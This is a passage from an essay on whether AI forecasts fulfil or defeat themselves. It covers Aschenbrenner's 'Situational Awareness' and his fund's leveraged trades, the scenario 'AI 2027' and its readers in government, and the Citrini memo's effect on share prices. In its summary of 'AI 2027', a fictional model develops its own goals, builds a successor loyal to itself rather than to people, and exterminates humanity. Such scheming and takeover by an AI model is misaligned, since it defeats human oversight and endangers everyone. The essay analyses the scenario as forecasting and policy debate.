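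The strong part of Aschenbrenner's argument is his count of tenfold gains in effective compute. Four such gains would, on Kaplan and colleagues' formula, reduce the loss by about 37 percent, but the formula does not predict what a model with that lower loss can do. Aschenbrenner estimated this by comparing models to schoolchildren, and his conclusion could be wrong even if every number in his trend is right. GPT-4 knew more law than most adults but made mistakes that few pupils would make, so it did not clearly match any particular school age.

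He also forecast that annual investment in AI would reach about $500 billion around 2026 and $8 trillion around 2030, and that the largest single cluster of chips would cost more than $1 trillion. He expected the United States government to take charge of AI development around 2027 or 2028, in a project like the Manhattan Project, to reach superintelligence before China.

### His predictions by December 2026

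Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checks some of these predictions against events up to May 2026. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) listed others when the essay appeared, including the bond sale and the leak in the table.

| Prediction in June 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One or two more generations of models would master a hard science test | Correct: two models had scored 88 and 94 percent by May 2026 |
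| Electricity would limit growth more than chips | Largely correct: the wait for large gas turbines has reached six years |
| AI investment of about $500 billion a year around 2026 | Correct, and perhaps too low |
| A single corporate bond sale of many hundreds of billions of dollars | Has not happened |
| A leak of key AGI breakthroughs to China's Communist Party within 12 to 24 months | Impossible to judge from public evidence |
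| A government AGI project around 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due; the laboratories remain private companies |
| AGI by 2027 | Not yet due |
| Investment of $8 trillion a year around 2030 | Not yet due |

These predictions have a good record, though many readers thought them absurd. Most of their success looks like foresight rather than self-fulfilment. Aschenbrenner's expectation that models would do better on a science test did not cause them to improve, and turbine makers were short of capacity because so many customers ordered at once.

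Aschenbrenner's forecast of a leak has to be treated differently because he meant it to be self-defeating: he wanted to persuade the laboratories to improve their security. If they listened and no leak occurred, he was right to warn them, but the public might not learn of a leak for years.

The spending forecast is the one that could most easily have fulfilled itself, and Aschenbrenner put money behind it.

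### The fund

He launched an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, alongside the essay. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet* reports that the fund returned 47 percent in the first half of 2025, compared with 6 percent for the main American share index. By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*).

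The fund invested in companies that would supply the expansion he had predicted. In the spring of 2026 its largest public holdings included the memory makers Sandisk and Micron and two companies that rent out AI computing, Nebius and CoreWeave. It also owned part of Anthropic and bet against software companies such as Adobe. The fund gained 439 percent in the first half of 2026, according to The Decoder.

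Borrowing magnified these gains. Fortune (2026) reports that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own and had grown to $45 billion. *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026) called it a $24 billion fund, but the two figures may count different things. An investor who has borrowed three dollars for each dollar of capital loses everything if the shares fall by 25 percent. In July 2026, Sandisk, Micron, Nebius and CoreWeave each fell by more than 35 percent, while Adobe rose.

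The fund's banks demanded more cash, and at the end of July it sold most of its public shares to Citadel, Ken Griffin's investment firm. Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026), in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*, attribute the wider fall to worries about the cost of the AI build-out and higher interest rates on debt. Shares in the fund's companies rose on news of the sale, so traders expecting a forced sale, rather than new doubts about AI, may have caused some of the earlier fall.

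Aschenbrenner later told investors that the fund had lost 65 percent in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 percent for the year to September. The figures are consistent, because a gain of 439 percent followed by a loss of 65 percent leaves about 1.89 times the starting sum. BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he wrote that many of his predictions had come true and that he had learned "how merciless the market is" towards those who are wrong.

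The fund then began buying again. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* lists its holdings on 30 September, including more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power for AI. SharonAI's shares fell 58 percent in October, though the fund may have sold some of its stake before then. In November the fund had more than $10 billion, mostly in private companies, and an Anthropic stake worth about $5 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

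He now expects the leading laboratories' combined revenue to exceed $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026. If it kept growing at that rate for five more quarters, it would reach about $470 billion a year, so its rivals would also have to grow very fast for the forecast to come true.

### Whether the essay moved capital

"Situational Awareness" easily passes the first tests. Investors read it, at least some of them believed it, and they gave Aschenbrenner money to invest. But they might have put that money into AI anyway. Friedman and Gross, for example, were already backing AI start-ups and had bought a large cluster of chips for them in 2023.

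The biggest spenders had made their plans before Situational Awareness was published in June 2024. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and invested again in January 2023, reportedly $10 billion. In March 2024, The Information reported that the two companies were planning a data centre that might cost $100 billion. Aschenbrenner used reports like this as evidence. He extrapolated from the direction the laboratories and their suppliers were already taking, which he knew partly because he had just worked at OpenAI.

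The fund was also small, with $1.5 billion in October 2025, less than half a percent of what Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent on capital projects that year. When a fund buys existing shares, the money goes to the previous owner, not to a builder of data centres. Anthropic had raised about $141 billion by October 2026. Even if the fund had paid $5 billion for its stake in Anthropic and all of it had gone to the company, that would have been less than 4 percent of the total.

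Share purchases can still help a company to build. When its share price rises, the company can raise more money by selling the same number of new shares, and banks lend to it more readily. The effect would be greatest for smaller businesses like Nebius and SharonAI. Zuckerman and colleagues report that other investors followed the fund's trades closely, so each purchase could have attracted more buyers, raised the price further and made Aschenbrenner look right. Fortune (2026) reports that the trading firm Jane Street lost roughly $15 billion in July as the fund's troubles pulled down share prices. If the fund's troubles could lower prices that much, its earlier purchases had probably raised some prices too.

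*Situational Awareness* probably described a build-out that was already under way and made parts of it somewhat cheaper to finance, especially between late 2025 and July 2026. Without the essay, the largest laboratories would have ordered much the same chips. Moore's Law is more likely to have changed investment, because chip makers and their suppliers put its dates into their own plans.

### Forecasts of a race with China

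The essay's other main argument, addressed to Washington, was that superintelligence would be the most important American defence project and that the country would lose its lead if the laboratories did not guard their secrets. Goldman credits Aschenbrenner with outsize influence in Washington. The closest thing to evidence of that influence came in November 2024, when a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

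The commission's proposal closely resembles his and came five months later, but its members could have got the idea elsewhere. Altman had used the same comparison in his first email to Musk in 2015, and American officials have often used it to call for large scientific programmes. Two years later the government has not taken over the laboratories, and one of them, Anthropic, has instead sold shares to the public.

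Critics of such essays argue that predicting a race helps to create it. If American officials expect China to hurry towards superintelligence, they will hurry too, and Chinese officials who see this will conclude that they were right to worry. Each government could then be racing only because it expects the other to. Racing and not racing would both be stable, like the two fixed points of an investment forecast with a threshold, and a widely believed forecast could determine which one happens.

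Defenders reply that the rivalry is older than the forecasts. China announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT and well before *Situational Awareness*. On this view, Aschenbrenner was describing a geopolitical rivalry that was already happening, as he had with spending.

The reply is correct about the rivalry, but it does not fully answer the charge. Two countries can compete in chips, factories and weapons without either trying to build a superintelligence by a certain date. China's 2017 plan covered AI in general and might have led to many useful products without a race to AGI. The essay added a prize that only one country could win and a forecast of when someone would win it. An official who believes this has a reason to reject any pause, as Vice-President JD Vance did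 in 2025, citing competition from China. Sarma and colleagues note that analysts disagree about whether the race itself is among the greatest dangers.

Evidence about China's reaction would help most, since the charge holds only if Chinese leaders sped up in response to American forecasts. Published plans do not show whether they did, and a government racing in secret would look much like one that wasn't racing to outside observers.

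### Borrowing against a forecast

Big technology companies paid for most of the early build-out from their profits. They now borrow more of the money, which they must repay on fixed dates. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that this borrowing was adding to the risks in the global financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The largest cloud companies were together on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, roughly the amount Aschenbrenner had predicted for a single sale.

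The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Anthropic's deal with Amazon is an example of circular financing. InterCapital reports that Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, while Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing over ten years. Some of Amazon's investment will return to it as sales. In another arrangement, a separate company borrowed money to buy Google's chips, which it leases to Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts that company's debt at about $35 billion, of which the chip designer Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. If Anthropic could not pay the rent, Broadcom could both lose a customer and owe money to the leasing company's lenders.

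Arrangements like these can be reasonable, because they let a young company with fast-growing sales obtain equipment it could not buy outright. But all the parties rely on the same forecast, so they would all be in trouble if it turned out to be wrong. According to PitchBook (2026), Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion already required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. When the company sold shares in November, at a considerably higher valuation, the price fell from a first-day close of $97 to below $74 within a week. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) reports that by 4 December the shares were about 45 percent above the offer price of $83. The company had hardly changed in that time, so investors must have been revising their guesses about its future.

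When companies borrow to act on a forecast, its timing matters as much as its direction. Suppose a company borrows $100 billion at 6 percent interest to build data centres, expecting AI to earn enough to repay the loan in 2028. If the earnings arrive in 2030 instead, the company owes $12 billion in extra interest and must find new lenders after its forecast has failed. If it can't find them, it stops building. A prediction that AGI would arrive early could then be wrong by several more years than the original two, because companies that believed it took on debts they could not carry through the delay. The forecast would have been self-fulfilling while it attracted money, then self-defeating once lenders wanted repayment. Aschenbrenner's fund went through much the same sequence in July, on a smaller scale and over a few weeks.

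The Bank's warning could also make a crash less likely. Lenders who take it seriously may ask for better security or lend less, which would slow the build-out a little.

The data centres would survive a crash. Telephone companies that borrowed heavily in the late 1990s went bankrupt after laying far more fibre-optic cable than anyone then needed, and later internet companies used that cable cheaply. Citadel likewise bought the fund's shares at a discount and could wait for them to recover. AI chips would lose their value faster than cable, because newer chips make them obsolete within a few years. A buyer of half-finished data centres in a slump would get useful buildings and power connections, but would have to replace many of the chips.

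## AI 2027 and its readers in government and the laboratories

Aschenbrenner wanted officials and investors to believe his forecast and act on it. Ten months later, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a forecast they hoped would be wrong. It is a story, told almost month by month, in which AI overtakes humans within about three years and, in one of two endings, kills them all.

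Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he distrusted its approach to safety, then founded the non-profit AI Futures Project. One co-author, Eli Lifland, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean had worked on AI safety and policy, and Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. About a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks.

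Readers had some reason to trust Kokotajlo. In a shorter scenario written in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had predicted American limits on chip exports to China, $100 million training runs and models that reason step by step. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement of the new scenario on Astral Codex Ten, also lists mistakes in the old one. For example, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years sooner than Kokotajlo had expected, and the rise in AI-written propaganda he had predicted never came.

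### The story and its two endings

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months. Its AI agents are clumsy in 2025 and improve gradually through 2026. Early in 2027 they write code well enough to speed up AI research, and within months they are doing most of the research themselves. China stays almost level by stealing the weights of OpenBrain's best model (the numbers needed to run a copy of it). The American government, which has begun to see AI as a weapon in cyberwarfare, draws the companies into a role similar to that of defence contractors. Both countries cut corners on safety because each fears that the other will not wait.

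By late 2027 OpenBrain has reason to think that its newest model, Agent-4, has goals of its own. A committee of officials and executives must decide whether to keep using it. In the race ending, they carry on, Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people, and the AI later exterminates humanity. In the slowdown ending, they stop to reassess, the government pools the American companies' computing power under OpenBrain, and engineers build an AI that people can control. Humans later settle the solar system, though at most a few dozen executives and officials hold the real power.

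The team wrote the race ending first, then added the other ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

Many readers took the title as a claim that AGI would arrive in 2027. The authors meant that 2027 was the single most likely year, not the median, which is the date by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029, and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year would be 2027, but the median would fall in 2029, when the total chance passes 50 percent.

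Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the team started writing. By publication it had moved to 2028, and the others' medians ranged from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s. The team kept the story's original timeline because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and, Alexander admitted, because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed.

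In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team had tried to make the story as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true in full. A story with ten steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, has only an 11 percent chance. Lifland thinks the detail is still worthwhile, because a specific hypothesis can be useful even when it is unlikely. But with so much detail, one missed event refutes very little, and the forecast's success will always be partly a matter of judgement.

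### A warning that was meant to be accurate

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that the scenario was not a recommendation. In a footnote, they said that people sometimes mix the two in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but that they were "emphatically" not doing this. They also wanted to start a broad public conversation about how to steer towards a good future, and promised prizes for the best rival scenarios.

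*AI 2027* aims both to predict accurately and to warn, and these aims conflict. If officials and executives take the warning seriously, they should become less willing to race, and the race ending should become less likely. The forecast would then be less accurate because the warning had worked. The scenario leaves out this possible influence, since nobody at OpenBrain, its fictional laboratory, has read *AI 2027*. Predicting the theft of the model weights could also make it less likely, because a laboratory that believed the prediction would tighten its security. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would prefer both warnings to be ignored, and scoring rules can create the same kind of bad incentive.

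An official could also draw the opposite lesson from the same story, that perhaps the United States should hurry because China is going to race and will steal whatever it cannot build. Critics of *Situational Awareness* feared this kind of self-fulfilling race, which would make the race ending more likely. Both reactions depend on believing the forecast, so we can't tell from powerful people's belief in it whether they wanted to slow down or hurry as a result.

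Critics immediately called *AI 2027* a self-fulfilling forecast. *Hyperstition*, an essay from late 2025, describes the criticism as so common that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised it directly with Kokotajlo and Alexander. One critic, Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic who studies AI's effects on society, objected that *AI 2027* made frightening outcomes look unavoidable and buried the points at which people could still change them.

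In Reboot's interview *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Huang summarizes Kokotajlo's reply. He did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he doubted that the scenario would influence decision-makers much. He said that policy proposals would follow, and that people would understand them better once they had seen where events were heading by default. He also preferred a public debate to asking a few powerful people to use their influence privately. Huang thought he probably underrated his own influence.

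It may seem odd to publish a warning while expecting it to change little, but I think the position is coherent.

If AI 2027 reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would be almost as accurate as before and well worth having written. The aims of forecasting accurately and warning readers conflict seriously only if powerful readers react strongly.

### Vance and the question of a pause

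Vice-President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," he told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist who had interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because of the arms race. If America paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" He worried that if China kept going, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

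An online critic took this as proof that the scenario had failed. The critic argued that the thriller about China distracted readers from the argument about safety, and that readers who were not already worried about AI would come away worried about China. The critic also complained that Chinese AI is always dangerous in the story and only American AI has a chance of being safe, so that making AI safe and beating China become the same project. The critic added that politicians who are offered a choice between pausing and winning will always choose winning.

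A defender replied that officials in Washington had been thinking about competition with China for over a decade and usually treated AI as one more technology in which America had to lead. The defender therefore found it remarkable that a vice-president discussed losing control of AI and did not dismiss a pause out of hand, and thought it reasonable to ask whether China would pause too.

The critic is right about how the story reads, but in the race ending an American AI kills everyone despite America's lead. The defender probably gives the scenario too much credit. Douthat brought up the pause, so Vance's willingness to talk about it is weak evidence that *AI 2027* gave him the idea. Vance's concern about China also predated the scenario. In February 2025, two months before it appeared, he told an AI summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future.

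Vance read AI 2027 and took it seriously enough to discuss, but in his remarks he did not connect it to any decision. By July 2026 Axios reported that the Trump administration had come to accept the idea of AI safety, though by then officials had many other reasons to do so.

### Readers in the laboratories

The scenario's date was already familiar to the AI laboratories. Kokotajlo and colleagues pointed out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In March 2025, a month before *AI 2027* appeared, Anthropic gave an earlier date, telling the White House to expect "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judges that forecast unlikely to come true.

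The laboratories had also influenced AI 2027. In 2022, the year he joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from 2029 to 2027. If the laboratories later behaved as he had described, this might be partly because he had described what he saw at OpenAI.

Huang, a laboratory employee, has said publicly that she got almost nothing from reading the scenario. She could not see where her own decisions came in. The fate of the world seemed to depend on whether a committee split six to four or four to six, which she found a bleak message for everyone not on the committee. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found the scenario depressing. Discouragement could make a forecast come true if people who might have resisted a race gave up, but one friend's reaction is very weak evidence of that effect.

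A more recent decision at Anthropic at least resembles what the forecasters wanted. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that laboratories wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and he committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day wait. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

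Lifland notes that his group had already written about such waiting periods. Amodei could have taken the idea from them, from his own staff, or from the many others who were by then discussing how to slow AI down. The resemblance alone doesn't show that *AI 2027* changed his mind.

### How the predictions have fared

The story contains enough dates and numbers for others to check it. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, found progress about one month behind the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, judged their own forecast more harshly. They compared the rate of progress on each measure with the rate in the story and estimated that overall progress was about 65 percent as fast. At that pace, 12 months of progress in the story would take about 18 months in reality. By August 2026 their estimate had risen to between 70 and 90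 percent.

| Prediction | Date in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | Mid-2025 | About 75 percent in June 2025 |
| AI agents score 65 percent on OSWorld, a test of using a computer | Mid-2025 | About 60 percent in August 2025 |
| AI automates much more programming | Early 2026 | Correct |
| China's best models are about six months behind America's | Mid-2026 | Correct: about seven months in August 2026 |
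| China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| The leading laboratory can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal insiders | Mid-2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI could not yet do so, in the forecasters' view |
| China steals the weights of a leading American model | February 2027 | Not yet due |
| AI can do all of the leading laboratory's programming | March 2027 | Not yet due |

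Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, pointed out that the average of 65 percent came mostly from benchmark scores and the construction of data centres. The scenario's main mechanism is AI speeding up AI research, and on that measure the forecasters' own estimate was only 17 percent of what they had predicted. One reply was that the laboratories' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. This suggests that customers found the models useful, but it does not show that AI was speeding up AI research.

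That changed in the autumn. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, so by the same conversion the speed-up from AI alone could be anywhere from about 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold.

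The technical predictions have held up better than the political ones. In the AI 2027 chapter "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government brings its AI companies together in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project concluded in August that this had not happened, while admitting that its staff were not experts on China. This prediction matters most for the charge of self-fulfilment, because if American forecasts of a race had alarmed China's leaders into joining one, we would expect to see roughly this kind of national project. Its absence is only modest evidence against the charge, since a secret programme might escape notice.

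### Why the authors changed their dates

If readers of *AI 2027* had sped up or slowed down AI development, its authors might have noticed and adjusted their forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and later updates record what they expected and why. In the table, AGI means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

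| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The model published with the scenario, plus doubts about it |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to that model, and signs that AI tools slowed some programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the story, and early results from a new model |
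| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model |
| April 2026 | About 18 months sooner | About 18 months sooner | Rapid progress in AI programming |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner | Slightly sooner | Data on programmers' productivity and laboratories' revenue |

In November 2026, after METR's estimate, the forecasters returned to their 2027 forecast. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" that year if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning AI so capable that a company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of AI that can do all office work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Three months earlier, the speed-up implied by METR's figures had less than a 4 percent chance under even their most aggressive model.

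None of the reasons in the table is that a government or laboratory changed course after reading *AI 2027*. Publication did affect the forecast, though, by drawing criticism of its model rather than by changing the events it predicted. An outside critic found mistakes in the model, the authors accepted several of them, and Lifland's median moved later by two years, partly because of corrections to the model.

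*AI 2027* may also have influenced AI Futures Project's later forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists, among its reasons for expecting AGI sooner, that some respected researchers at AI companies still thought automated research was close. Some of those researchers have presumably read *AI 2027*. If it influenced them, the forecasters were treating their own opinion as independent evidence, as can also happen when they cite investment in AI. The effect is probably slight, because the update gave these opinions little weight.

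Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they had never been clear about whether their forecast dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Since August, the dates have been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a long pause imposed by a government would not make them wrong.

This removes much of the conflict between accuracy and warning, but the new dates show only when AGI could arrive, not when it probably will. Nobody could check whether those dates were right if the world heeded the warning.

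News coverage in January 2026 also showed how little control forecasters have over what readers remember. Several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of the world, mostly by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with a median or a model's output in the new one. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published in April 2025, MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, had expected a backlash and wished that *AI 2027* had predicted it more prominently. Its authors added a clarification to the top of the scenario only in November 2025. Anyone who dismissed AI warnings because of the January headlines would have had to reconsider ten months later.

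### From prediction to proposal

Huang had asked why the authors did not wait and publish the scenario and their policy ideas together. The policy ideas came 15 months after the scenario, in July 2026, when Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced *AI 2040: Plan A*. They described the plan as what should happen rather than what will happen.

In the new story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. The companies publish all their AI research, dozens of other companies catch up with the leaders, and each side accepts that the other could destroy its AI computing power if the agreement broke down. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The website presents this plan alongside four alternatives, which correspond to other ways the United States might respond or fail to respond.

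AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also states which parts are forecasts. The authors recommend that governments adopt the plan but do not expect them to. The scenario is a long conditional forecast of what would happen if they adopted it. Readers who acted on *AI 2027* would have made its race ending less likely, whereas readers who act on *AI 2040* would bring about the condition on which its predictions depend. In 2025 the authors denied wanting a self-fulfilling prophecy, but for the new scenario one would be the best possible result.

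They give another reason for writing a plan as a story. They argue that most AI policies look worse once somebody tries to write a detailed and plausible account of how they succeed, because doing so reveals hidden difficulties and side effects. This seems a fair test, though an author can make a plan appear to work by inventing characters who cooperate more than real people would. Each step added to a plan also makes the whole sequence less likely, as it does in a forecast. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, called for a large set of competing scenarios, some predictions and some plans, which would make it easier to notice when one author's story had gone too smoothly.

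The plan's prospects looked poor from the start. Axios' *First look* mentioned a deadlocked Congress and tension with China, and Kokotajlo told its reporter that it was good to recommend the right thing even to an audience that was "probably not going to listen". In a November essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first, and said little about international agreements. Lifland answered that America's lead over China is much too short for a slowdown at home to be enough.

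Amodei's objection is close to Vance's, and *AI 2040* is largely an attempt to answer it. Lifland wants American companies to pause first, partly to show China that they are serious, and then to negotiate. If China was still determined to race, the companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Whether this would work depends on how Chinese leaders would interpret a pause, which a story written by Americans cannot establish.

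By Lifland and colleagues' own forecasts, the plan's timetable now looks late. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, an international agreement in 2029 would come about two years after AI had taken over AI research. They therefore now ask the whole industry to pause as soon as possible, with the agreement to follow.

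## The Citrini scenario and the share sell-off of February 2026

Investors' reactions to a scenario are easier to trace than officials' reactions to *AI 2027*, because investors can act within hours and their trades affect share prices. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known by its headline, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is a fictional memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. Citrini, a small American research firm founded by James van Geelen, wrote it with Alap Shah, an investment manager, and published it on Sunday 22 February 2026. The next day, shares in several companies that appear in the memo fell 4 to 9 percent.

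In the memo, AI has worked as well as its admirers hoped, and the economy has collapsed as a result. American unemployment is 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak. The memo's first lines describe this as "a scenario, not a prediction". Van Geelen later put its probability at 10 to 15 percent, according to a summary of the Odd Lots podcast interview *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026).

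### The feedback loop

In the scenario, the trouble starts with software companies. By 2026 a competent developer with an AI coding agent can copy the main functions of a business program in weeks, so a customer who threatens to do this gets a 30 percent discount. Software companies also charge by the user, so a client that cuts 15 percent of its staff cancels 15 percent of its licences. ServiceNow, which sells programs for automating office work, reacts to slower growth by cutting its own staff and spending the savings on AI.

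The same thing then happens across the economy:

1. AI gets better and cheaper.
2. Companies replace office workers with it, and profits rise.
3. Those workers lose their income or take worse-paid jobs, and spend less.
4. Companies that sell to consumers lose sales.
5. To protect their profits, these companies replace more workers with AI, and the cycle repeats.

Citrini put office workers at half of American employment and about three-quarters of discretionary spending, so in its scenario a small loss of office jobs does a lot of damage. Companies keep buying AI even as their sales fall, because they pay for it with the money they save on wages. In the memo's example, a company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million, which lowers its combined costs by $15 million.

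Meanwhile, consumers let AI agents shop for them. The agents check every delivery service, so DoorDash loses customers who ordered from it out of habit. The agents also avoid the card fees of 2 to 3 percent that American Express depends on. Software companies that investors bought with borrowed money then default on their loans, and the life insurers that financed those loans take losses. By mid-2028, well-paid homeowners are struggling with their mortgages.

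The memo described this as a loop with "no natural brake". Whether it has one depends on how large each round of wage losses is compared with the one before. Suppose AI removes $100 billion of wages. If the lost sales lead companies to cut another $50 billion, then $25 billion and so on, the total approaches $200 billion and the loop dies out. If every round is at least as large as the last, the losses grow until something else stops them. The memo's claim depends on rounds of that size, but it doesn't estimate how large they would be.

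A few weeks later, Chen (2026) modeled a similar spiral mathematically in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*. In the model, workers' share of national income falls as companies adopt AI and rises as AI creates new kinds of work. If new work appears quickly enough, the share holds up. If AI improves somewhat faster, the share falls and then settles at a lower level, and above a certain speed it collapses unless the government intervenes. Chen calls the model a stress test, not a forecast. The exact threshold is doubtful because the short proof treats weak demand as steadying workers' share, when in the spiral it should push that share down further.

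### The trading day of 23 February

The memo circulated on trading desks and social media over the weekend, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. Sosnick (2026), writing at lunchtime on Monday in *Mr. Market’s Malign Mood*, said the S&P 500 had nevertheless opened roughly flat and briefly risen before software and then financial shares dropped. The S&P 500 closed down 1 percent and the Dow Jones index 1.7 percent, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026).

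Individual companies fell much further. The figures below come from Vlastelica and Ford's *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*, from a Taipei Times (2026) article, and from a CNN report quoted in Observational Epidemiology's *Traders who have ignored threats to Fed independence, erratic trade policy* (2026).

| Share | Change on 23 February | In the memo? |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Down 13 percent, its worst day since 2000 | No |
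| KKR (private equity) | Down 8.9 percent | Yes |
| American Express | Down 7.2 percent | Yes |
| DoorDash | Down 6.6 percent | Yes |
| Uber, Visa, Mastercard, Capital One, Apollo | Each down 4 percent or more | Yes |
| A fund of software shares | Down 4.8 percent | Several software companies |

Investors had other news to react to. The Supreme Court had just struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, and he had answered with a new tariff on all imports and then raised it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the European Union and India had suspended trade talks with the United States. WTOP's market summary put the tariffs first and AI second. On Monday Anthropic also announced that its coding tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM machines. Zacks' *Stock Market News for Feb 24, 2026* (2026) attributed the fall in cybersecurity shares to another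 Anthropic product, a tool that scans code for flaws.

The sell-off also began before the memo. On 12 February, ten days before Citrini published it, the S&P 500 lost 1.6 percent as investors dumped companies that AI might harm, according to Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*. That was a bigger fall than the one on 23 February. On 17 February, *Infl-AI-tion Risks* (Flight, 2026) said that fear of AI displacing existing businesses was already "driving macro markets". The falling shares were also partly the reason for the memo, which van Geelen wrote in part to explain why software and financial technology shares had been falling all year while bonds rose, according to Spoken Goods' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario*.

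IBM's loss almost certainly had more to do with COBOL than with the Citrini memo, and tariffs could account for much of the fall in the wider index. DoorDash's fall is the best evidence that the memo affected share prices. Tariffs and COBOL have little to do with food delivery, and the memo had used DoorDash as its "poster child" for businesses that AI agents would destroy.

### What daily prices can establish

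Economists use event studies to estimate how news affects share prices. They predict a share's move from how it usually moves with a benchmark, then subtract that prediction from the actual move. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applies this method to 31 companies. From 23 to 25 February, eight companies that maintain or modernise old computer systems, including IBM, did 6.4 percentage points worse than expected. Sixteen financial companies, including American Express and Capital One, did 2.6 points worse. When the count starts on the 24th, the first group did 0.9 points worse than expected and the second did 0.3 points better, so nearly all of the movement happened on Monday the 23rd.

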